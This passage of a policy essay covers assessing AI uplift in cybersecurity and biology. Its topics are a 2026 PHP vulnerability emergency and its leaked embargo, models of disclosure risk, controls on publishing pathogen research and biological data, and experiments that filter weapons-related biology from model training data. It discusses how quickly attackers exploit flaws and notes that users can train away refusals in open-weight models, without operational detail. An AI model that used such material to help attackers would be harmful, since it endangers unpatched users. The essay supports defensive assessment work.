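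The same secrecy makes that expectation hard to confirm. In biology, researchers at SecureBio and RAND could use participants' notebooks to show that bad advice had caused many of the failures in the Active Site trial, but no outsider could check the NNSA's tests of Claude this way. If the government's specialists had asked poor questions or set their threshold too high, the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

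An assessor should keep the estimate separate from the confidence in it. It is defensible to conclude "probably little uplift, based on secrecy and expert opinion, with no published classified result", but not "no uplift", since published evidence of danger may be missing only because nobody is allowed to publish it.

The judgement should also be dated, because it may not hold for later models. Government secrecy limits a model that can only repeat published information. That limit will matter less as models get better at reasoning from general science, but outsiders will find the results just as hard to check. Cleared specialists would have to repeat their tests on each substantially more capable model, because only they could tell whether answers that used to be wrong were now right.

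## Assessing AI when the published code is itself the target

If a model reports a flaw in an open-source program, whose code anyone can read, any competent programmer can run the program to check the report, whereas very few people are allowed to check a model's answer to a question about nuclear weapon design. The public code is also what an attacker wants to break into, unlike public material in biology or chemistry, which describes something dangerous.

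A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A flaw can sit in public code for years before anyone notices it. Until then, no web page describes it, so a model has to find it by analysing the code. A capable model can then write an exploit and run it.

The argument that everything is already on the internet fails badly in this field because, although the code is public, perhaps nobody knows what is wrong with it. A fair baseline is what the same person would find in the same code, in the same time, with ordinary programming and testing tools.

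Defenders also have an unusual advantage. Once someone finds a flaw, the programmers who maintain the code can repair it and send the new version to every user, which nobody can do for a weakness in the human body.

### Coordinated disclosure

People who find a flaw often use a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately, and the maintainer prepares a repair, sometimes giving it early to large companies that run the software. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until an agreed date, when the maintainer publishes the repair and the details follow. This period of secrecy, called an embargo, is meant to end in public disclosure, unlike the lasting limits that some scientists want for certain biological data.

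Users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have not heard of, which is a reason to publish soon. But publication also tells attackers, which is a reason to wait for the repair. Waiting is safe only while no attacker finds the flaw independently. If such discoveries happen at random and at a steady average rate, then:

**chance that an attacker finds the flaw during the embargo = 1 − e^(−length of embargo ÷ average time to discovery)**

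Suppose attackers would take two years on average to find a particular flaw. The chance that they find it during a ten-week embargo is then about 9%. If AI cuts the average to six months, the chance rises to about 32%. (Both averages are invented.) Maintainers can lower the risk again by preparing repairs faster, perhaps by using AI themselves.

Developers cannot keep a flaw secret by publishing a repair without describing the flaw, because the changed code gives a skilled reader a good idea of where it was. Every user who has not yet installed the repair is then more exposed than before. How much more depends on how long attackers need to produce a working exploit.

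### Does AI shorten the time to an attack?

Attackers were getting faster before AI could help them much. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time between a flaw's repair and its first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. Few AI systems could write working exploits in those years, so AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

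The security company VulnCheck reported in *State of Exploitation* (2025) that 32.1% of the flaws it newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2025 showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. AI could not have shortened the time between publication and attack for those flaws, although it might have helped someone find them. Neither company's figures separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't, so they provide little evidence of its effect.

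Experiments can at least measure how much a public description of a flaw helps a model. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) with the public description and one (7%) without it. The sample is tiny, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The agents only had to demonstrate that a flaw existed, and they did better when they had more information about it.

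These results suggest that publication helps an attacker who uses AI. They do not show how much time AI saves, because nobody attempted the same tasks without it. Measuring that would require timing each person in four groups, one for each combination of working with or without AI and with or without the description. The models are also old. By 2026, researchers using newer ones were finding serious flaws with no published repair to guide them, and the best-known example led to an emergency in October.

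### The PHP emergency

PHP is an open-source programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

People had already come close to the problem. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month audit of PHP's code in 2024 by a security firm, which concentrated on the most critical parts because money was short. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the history of one of the flaws to the same year. PHP's security team decided by consensus, and every repair it considered risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server,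 so work on it stalled and restarted for months.

In 2026 researchers used AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine the programming language PHP. On 11 August the security firm Calif, which had working exploits, privately reported two flaws to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation's security staff made fixing them their top priority.

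People without AI failed to find an exploit in 2024, and people with AI succeeded in 2026. Because the code was public both times, this suggests that AI helped. But the later researchers were different people, there were more of them, and the 2024 auditors had a limited budget, so it is unclear how far Calif would have got without AI.

#### The embargo leaks

The foundation spent the following weeks getting fixes to the companies that host the most websites. Two days before the release, rumours appeared on social media. A forum user who had helped to break the embargo later said that they had not known about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated, and the foundation believes that these sped up other people's attempts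 to build an exploit.

The foundation brought publication forward by a day, to 21 October, 71 days after the private report. It could not publish sooner because it was still packaging the repair. Early that morning Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the repair in confidence, released it to its own customers. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the repair "while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release".

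Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. The chief executive may have been closer to the truth on that point, since Amazon later described some exploitation before the embargo ended, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Even so, a few skilled attackers having a head start is a poor reason to inform all the other attackers a few hours before most users can respond. If attacks are under way, it is better to release the fix to everyone at once.

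Companies and government agencies took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that this was a precaution and that the downtime is not evidence of hacking. The downtime was still a harm caused by the news of the flaws.

#### What attackers achieved by 26 October

Much of the early evidence came from decoy servers, which researchers leave open to watch what attackers do. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Only 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity confirmed 35 successful intrusions on a separate set of unpatched decoys, but he had deliberately configured them to favour the attacker.

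Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had withdrawn a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws because it could not confirm the connection. Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote that week that the public exploits did not appear to work. Calif and Trail of Bits had working exploits but had kept them private. Withholding them probably gave users more time, even though the flaws were already public knowledge.

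#### What came out afterwards

Some attacks had already succeeded without anyone reporting them. On 29 October the security company Dream described 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The attackers, whom Dream suspects of being Chinese, had narrowed about 19,000 devices to a list of 240 and compromised a tenth of those. On 22 of the 24 firewalls they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful exploitations. Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*).

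Dream found evidence that the attackers had used several AI tools. As with other misuse reports, this does not measure uplift. It does not measure speed either. The attacks came very quickly, two or three days after the repair, but the attackers seem to have developed their exploit independently and may have started before 21 October.

The feared wave of hacking had still not come by 30 October. Whittaker judged that the embargo had largely held, and attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known attacks does not answer that question, because there would presumably have been more if operators had not rushed to repair their servers or take them offline.

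Two weeks after the first repairs, Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) counted nearly 30 million servers without the update and urged users to install a second round of repairs. On 23 November, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported a related flaw.

### Does open code help attackers or defenders more?

Anyone who wants to attack PHP can give its entire source code to an AI model and ask for flaws. The attacker needs only one that works on a server whose owner has been slow to install updates. This is the argument against publishing code, and AI strengthens it by making flaws easier to find.

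Defenders can run the same search, and a fix removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Calif and Trail of Bits could audit PHP without permission because its code is public. If the code had been private, outsiders would have had more trouble finding the flaws, including most of the people who reported them. Closing the code now would achieve little because copies are already widespread.

A simple model shows how the balance between attackers and defenders could shift. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. An attacker can use only the flaws that defenders have not found and repaired.

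| Share attackers find | Share defenders find and repair first | Flaws left for attackers to use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |

If attackers and defenders improve equally, the danger rises at first and then falls. It peaks when AI is good enough to find many flaws but defenders still miss half of them. Unequal improvement has a far larger effect, whichever side it favors.

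The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently probably understates how much defenders gain by searching first. Several teams found the same two flaws in PHP within months of each other, perhaps because they used similar tools. If attackers' models tend to find what defenders' models have already found, early repairs will leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit than the table suggests. The same overlap makes embargoes riskier, since an attacker may soon find a flaw that a friendly researcher has just found.

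#### How quickly users install repairs

A repair protects only the people who install it. Suppose users repair half of the still-vulnerable servers in each fixed period. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how many servers would still be exposed when a working exploit appears. The last column assumes that half of all servers never get a repair, which is about what the security group Cisco Talos feared for vulnerable PHP systems.

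| Exploit arrives after | Time to repair half of the remaining servers | Exposed, if all servers eventually get the repair | Exposed, if half never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 13% | 56% |
| 3 days | 10 days | 81% | 91% |
| 3 days | 1 day | 13% | 56% |

If AI makes attackers ten times as fast, users have to install repairs ten times as fast to stay as safe as they were. Large companies with automatic updates might be able to do this. Speed makes no difference for abandoned servers, which nobody updates, and PHP's maintainers issue no repairs for versions older than 8.2. Replacing those servers would do more good than updating the others faster.

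#### Who gets the strongest models first

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. The dates mostly support this, since Calif reported the flaws in August and the earliest described attempts to exploit them came in October. Somebody could still have used the flaws quietly before then.

A developer can try to give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before it goes on general sale. The head start has to be long enough to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair installed. PHP's repair came 71 days after the private report, and millions of servers still lacked it two weeks later. A month's lead would have helped defenders find the flaws but been far too short to fix them. An assessor judging an early-access scheme should ask when flaws were repaired and the repairs installed, as well as how many flaws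 the model found.

The people who most need early access may also be the least able to use it. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, the list of known, unrepaired flaws will grow, and it would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team in May, five months before the emergency. According to Barnes in *The PHP Foundation launches an ecosystem security team*, the team's aims include arranging access to new security tools and finding solutions for projects that have no active maintainer.

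## Choosing a control: limits on publication and on access to data

A software embargo can end once maintainers have fixed the flaw. Biologists whose results could help someone cause harm usually have no fix to wait for, so they have to decide how much to release, to whom and when. The table lists their options, roughly from least to most strict.

| Control | Who usually decides | Main cost to legitimate research |
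|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Authors and journals | None |
| Publish a summary without the details needed to repeat the work | Authors and journals, sometimes on a government's advice | Other scientists cannot check the work or build on it |
| Give the details only to approved users | Whoever holds the data, such as an institution, a repository or a funder | Paperwork, waiting, the expense of running the service, and mistaken refusals |
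| Delay publication | Authors and journals, sometimes at a government's request | Lost time, which matters most during an outbreak |
| Withhold the work | Authors, or a government with the power to classify it | Nobody else can use the results, and other teams may repeat the work without knowing |

The order is not strict, since a slow approval process can cost a researcher more than a short delay.

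Journals do not review everything that biologists publish. Many authors first post a preprint, a version that goes online before peer review, and preprint servers check submissions quickly. Sharma, Singh and colleagues screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from bioRxiv, a large biology server, to find out how much of this material might deserve a closer look (*The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, 2026). A keyword search kept 2,361 preprints, and an AI model scored the 1,000 most recent of these against criteria drawn mostly from government policies, flagging 232.

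If the remaining preprints are similar, the model would flag about 1% of the total, or roughly five a week over the two years. A small team of experts could read that many. But a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous. Experts did not check the model's scores on a large scale, and its scores differed too often between runs to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any criterion. The keyword search would also have missed papers that used unexpected terms.

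Sharma and colleagues favour combining the middle options, with journals keeping abstracts open but giving detailed methods only to researchers who prove their identity. The US government tried to arrange a similar system in 2011.

### The influenza papers of 2011–2012

Two research teams with US government funding, one in the Netherlands and the other in the United States and Japan, submitted papers on avian influenza to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board advises the government on biological research that someone could misuse. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it had no legal authority over publication and could only make recommendations.

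In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the papers without certain details that could enable direct misuse. The health department agreed. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board was mainly concerned about deliberate harm and, at least at first, less worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need should still have the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The board therefore recommended publishing a summary and giving approved users access to the details. This depended on someone choosing those users and sending them the details.

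After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and public health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March and reversed its position. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing one paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of the other, which it said still needed some revisions. The health secretary accepted this advice on 20 April. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May and *Science* followed in June.

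#### Why the board changed its mind

CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* gives the board's official reasons. The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse on a scale that threatened public health. New evidence suggested the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in the virus. The board also thought countries could prepare for a pandemic only if they shared information freely.

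Ken Berns, a board member, added a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board had found that "there wasn't a good international mechanism for forwarding the details", and no agency was willing to take on the job.

If the revised papers really were less worrying, the board made its first recommendation with incomplete information and should have asked the authors for clarification sooner. If redaction was merely impractical, the board may have supported publishing work it would have preferred to restrict. The six votes against the second paper suggest that a sizable part of the board still had doubts, even with better information.

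The dispute is therefore weak evidence against managed access, because nobody had the chance to try it. It is better evidence that a government needs a working system before a difficult paper arrives, since arranging one afterwards takes months and journals cannot wait indefinitely. The review also caused a delay. *Nature* published more than six months after the board began work, although *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* says that the redacted papers were due out in March.

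Redaction may also be less effective now than in 2012, when someone who wanted the missing details would have needed the expertise to work them out or the money to repeat the research. More capable AI models could reduce the need for expertise, so a reviewer today should ask how long the redacted details are likely to stay unknown.

### The rules in December 2026

The US government issued its first policy for overseeing this kind of research on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. It issued further rules in 2014, 2017 and 2024. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July, replaced them all.

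The new policy mostly controls experiments, so that the most dangerous results are never produced and can't be published. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a biological agent more dangerous in a way that could seriously harm society. If a project only might have that result, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The body should normally answer within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

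The policy is much less strict about publication. It says journals "should consider" special review procedures and editors could examine some papers more strictly than usual. But it requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and an agency can make limits on information a condition of a grant. The authors, their employer and their funder can therefore all influence what goes into a paper before a journal sees it.

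The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences still allows funding for research done entirely on a computer, even if it involves designing new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy's other restrictions apply once someone plans to make the result in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. The policy does not limit who can use biological data to train a model.

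#### Delays and complaints

Federal agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish their guidance, although another passage in the policy seems to give them until January 2027. According to a list of policy changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, with entries up to 16 November, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had not yet set its own requirements. Work the NIH had already identified as possibly dangerous was still on hold.

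The hold began in 2025 and covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy leaves so much uncertain that it could prove both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that other specialists fear the policy will leave countries less prepared for outbreaks.

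Some of the uncertainty follows from a deliberate choice to have scientists judge the possible consequences of any project under the new rule. Older rules used a limited list of pathogens, which is easy to apply but misses new threats. Judging consequences can cover those threats, but two universities may judge the same experiment differently.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) addresses the data that the July policy does not cover. The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much each kind would be expected to help an AI model learn dangerous capabilities. The great majority of data would stay completely open.

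| Level | Expected contribution to dangerous capabilities | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Little or none; most biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | Lowest of the restricted levels | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Higher | Users must also prove their identity and credentials |
| BDL-3 | Higher again | Someone must approve each use, and the work takes place in a secure computing environment |
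| BDL-4 | Highest | Users must also pass screening beforehand, under the closest monitoring |

In a secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY does this for health records in England, which shows that scientists can do useful work this way. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models.

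The proposal is aimed at specialised models trained on biological data. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern. Data levels would therefore do little to reduce the uplift that novices get from a chatbot's explanations, which the biology trials measured. They might do more to limit what experts could design with a specialised model.

Such models depend heavily on their training data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will keep learning from large datasets, and two models did worse on related tasks when their developers left some viral data out of training (see the next section). Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses for further testing and acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could reach the same capabilities by generalising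 from less restricted data.

#### Who would decide

The rules would cover only newly created data. Congress would set up an independent board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics to write them. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body.

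Some of these features respond to complaints about existing controls. The NIH limits access to individual genetic data to protect people's privacy, and its committees can take months to answer a request. Researchers find some decisions arbitrary and have almost no way to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the rules to bind every scientist, including those at private companies, whereas most earlier rules applied only to people with government grants. They suggest that the NIH start with the research it funds if Congress is slow to act.

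They also criticise earlier policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", because the phrase is vague. Yet their definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase. They expect the board to turn the definitions into objective rules, with details such as the amount of data in question. Until it does, scientists would face much the same uncertainty as under the July policy.

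The restrictions would be expensive. Secure environments would need enough computing power to train AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared environment so that small laboratories can comply. A less obvious problem is the effect on academic careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a scholar at the University of Virginia, discusses a similar proposal for biological AI tools from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Promotion committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for releasing software and models openly, and most would give no credit for a controlled release. The scientist would also have to keep the access service running for years.

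Controls on access to data might reduce the need for other restrictions. If the data needed to make a model dangerous were hard to get, developers could release open-weight models with less worry about users adding dangerous capabilities.

### Would it have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The same University of Virginia scholar applied the proposal to the first months of 2020 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome sequence of the virus openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus worked, and vaccine designers were using the results. Much of that research might have fallen into the proposal's upper levels.

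Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But in January 2020, a panel of experts would have had to decide before anyone knew how significant the outbreak would be, and the decision might have been needed before the panel could meet.

The deadlines in the July 2026 policy illustrate the possible delay, although they apply to funding for experiments, not to data. A 90-day review that began on 10 January 2020 would have ended on 9 April, four weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The policy also allows a 30-day emergency review, but on public health grounds this is available only after officials declare an emergency. The United States did so on 31 January, so a 30-day review starting then would have ended on 1 March.

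A better system would do most of its checking in advance. Researchers who had already proved their identity and agreed to the rules could receive new data on the first day, and only newcomers would wait. The rules could also open outbreak data automatically when a named health agency reported that a new disease was spreading between people. This would sometimes open data about an outbreak that soon faded, and nobody could close it again, but keeping data closed during an outbreak that continued to spread could delay a vaccine. Bloomfield and colleagues would instead leave such exceptions to panels of experts, so whether their proposal would have passed the test depends on how quickly a panel could have met and decided.

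### Old data, other countries and revealing labels

No new rule can recall data that is already public, so Bloomfield and colleagues try to control only new data. How much that achieves depends on how quickly the field produces it. If the total doubled every two years, half of all the data would be new after two years and three quarters after four. New data may also be more detailed. But if the existing data is enough to train a dangerous model, controlling new data will not prevent someone from training one.

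Other countries might not adopt the rules. Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with a formal system for overseeing research that someone could misuse, and a scientist anywhere can download data that another country publishes. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that their system can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts something similar. They think agreement is possible because no country gains when dangerous capabilities spread. They also cite the international rules for sharing data from the Human Genome Project.

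That precedent is not very close, since the countries in the genome project agreed to share data, not to restrict it. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) offer a better argument in a conversation on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, noting that the United States produces most of the data that would fall into the upper levels. American rules could therefore have a large effect at first, even if no other country followed. The effect would shrink if the rules pushed that research abroad.

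Labels create a third problem, because anyone who sees a dataset marked BDL-4 learns that experts consider it among the most dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, and their demand for clear, specific rules makes the problem worse, since outsiders can learn more from clearer rules about what to look for. Their controls partly answer the objection, because a label helps an attacker much less if the data stays in a secure environment that records every visit. A label would do more harm on data that is already public, which is another reason to leave such data out of the scheme. For the same reason, a preprint server that screens papers for risk would be wise to keep its list of flagged papers private.

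### Criteria for judging a control

RAND's filters for maps and other geospatial data covered whether information was useful, unique and worth withholding. For biological research in the age of AI, an assessor can adapt them into four questions. How much of the information could people still get elsewhere? How much capability would they lose without it? How much would the control hinder legitimate research? Could anyone undo the decision later?

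The first two questions belong together, because a control works only on people who have no other source:

**average loss of capability = share of people with no other source × capability each of them loses**

Suppose that half of the people who might misuse the information could not find it elsewhere, and that lacking it would cut their chance of success by 40%. If both halves started with the same chance, the control would reduce the average chance of success by 20%. If a new AI model then allowed most of that half to manage without the information, the reduction might fall to 5%, but the control would restrict researchers as much as before. A control that was worthwhile when a government adopted it may therefore stop being worthwhile.

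| Control | Available elsewhere? | Capability removed | Cost to research | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting the influenza papers | Not yet, but two teams had done similar work | Disputed; the board changed its own view | High, with no system for sharing the details | Yes, by publishing later |
| Refusing federal funds for dangerous experiments | Possibly, if private funders or other countries pay | Nobody has measured it | High for the projects on hold | Partly; lost time and staff may not come back |
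| Biosecurity Data Levels | Old data yes, new data mostly no | Some evidence from models trained without certain data | Low for most data, high for the upper levels | Restricted data can be opened, but open data cannot be recalled |

The last column gives some reason to begin with the stricter option when the evidence is poor, because a journal can later publish what it held back but cannot withdraw what people have already copied. Pannu argues similarly in Axios that experts are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, and that the worst outcomes are worth preventing even without knowing when they might happen.

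Taken too far, this reasoning would justify withholding almost anything, as Judge Warren's comparison of worst cases could have done in 1979. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, particularly in an outbreak. A government can limit both dangers by giving each restriction an expiry date. Officials who wanted to renew a restriction would have to show that the information was still hard to get elsewhere and that withholding it still made a difference.

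## Testing a control: leaving published knowledge out of a model

An AI developer can exclude a public document from the text used to train a model. This practice is called training-data filtering. Anyone can still look the document up, but the model is less able to explain it, combine it with other sources or help a reader who gets stuck. When the information is already public, such help accounts for much of the uplift a model provides.

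The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge inside it, and users can undo that training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language summary of the group's experiment, argues that a model with no dangerous knowledge would be little help even if it never refused a request.

A developer can update an output classifier, such as the one Anthropic uses for nuclear conversations, at any time, but the classifier protects only the developer's own service. The developer has to filter the training data before training begins, but this filtering affects every copy of the model.

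Many developers filter their training data, but few disclose much about how they do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection AI removed unnecessary personal data and sexually explicit material, and it leaves filters for specific harms to future work. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that none of the companies that reported filtering for safety had published their method, how much data they removed or how the filtering affected the model.

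### Training the same model with and without the material

To test filtering, researchers choose a category of text and use software to screen the whole training collection for it. They train at least two models from scratch, one on all the text and the others on what remains after filtering, and give them all the same tests. If filtering works, the filtered models do worse than the unfiltered one on the chosen category and about as well on everything else. The models need to be the same size and train on the same amount of text, since a model trained on less text might also do worse.

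In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The knowledge to be left out was biology related to misuse, represented by research papers they considered fairly harmless in themselves. They used a list of about 6,000 technical terms to flag suspicious documents. More than 90% of the collection passed this check, leaving the rest for a small AI classifier to review. The screening added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

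The researchers tried several combinations. Their strict filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. On one set of test documents, the list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. A lighter filter used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the final stage, when the training data contained a higher proportion of science.

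A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the material, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each possible answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

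| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Lighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Because guessing alone scores 25% on the first two tests, the fall in the score understates the effect. A fairer measure is:

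**share of measured knowledge removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) ÷ (unfiltered score − score from guessing)**

By this measure, the lighter filter removed 50% of the target knowledge in the multiple-choice format and 84% in the other format. The strict filter removed 42% in multiple choice and all of it in the other format. EleutherAI's description of the best results as close to chance fits the other format much better than multiple choice. The remaining multiple-choice score could come from real knowledge or from clues in the answers that the researchers failed to remove.

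The unfiltered model also had little knowledge for the filter to remove. It got fewer than half of the target questions right, because the researchers had limited money and aimed for a score of only about 50% on the original test. A filter that works on this model may not work on one that knows more biology.

General ability hardly changed even though the filter discarded a twelfth of the collection, which is encouraging. The researchers also tested school and college biology separately, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the target. That makes sense for checking the filter, but the results are little help in judging what a virologist working on vaccines would lose.

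#### How long the effect lasted

Users can train an open-weight model further, so a filter's effect has to last through that training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The best alternative safeguards, which developers add after training, failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, which matters to companies that adapt open models to their own documents.

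The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think obtaining suitable text would be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the papers and questions in their experiment cost more than $200,000 to assemble. If so, leaving knowledge out of a model gives more lasting protection when that knowledge is scattered or hard to recognise than when somebody has already organised it. A state programme with its own specialists could assemble the text more easily than a novice could.

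The researchers also replaced the missing papers with deliberately false ones. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught the models to recognise the style of a correct answer.

### When the model can look things up

A model can still read a paper that was left out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summary, but scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

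This is a serious limit, because many AI systems now search the web while they work. The researchers suggest that filtering may matter less for these systems, since a user who can search for the information does not need the model. This repeats the argument from public availability and has the same weakness.

The test may also overstate how well a filtered model would do with a real search engine. The researchers gave the model one correct passage and chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from it. A real search returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a model trained on little material about a subject may choose poor search terms or rely on the wrong pages. No published comparison in this group tested filtered and unfiltered models with the same search tool on a task that required combining many documents. Until one does, an assessor should treat a filtered model with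 web access as a different system from the same model without it.

The same limit could be useful to a company that runs its own model. EleutherAI suggests letting the filtered model read from a library of sensitive papers when it answers verified users. Everyone else would use the model without the library. Scientists would keep most of the benefit, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, as with Biosecurity Data Levels.

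Filtering could also affect what the public can learn in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censorship, warns that the same techniques can suppress political views or information about historical events. Someone who filters a public dataset can influence every model that other developers train on it, perhaps without those developers knowing. As people come to rely on AI for information, a subject missing from the models may become obscure even though every document about it remains online. A developer can reduce this danger by publishing the categories it removes, though a very detailed list could help an attacker.

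### Harmless stand-ins and dangerous text

Researchers often test filtering on a harmless subject so that they can publish their data and results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic instead filtered out text about actual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on a related test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, filtering removed a third of the knowledge the test measured. The researchers found no significant loss of performance on ordinary biology and chemistry, prose or computer code.

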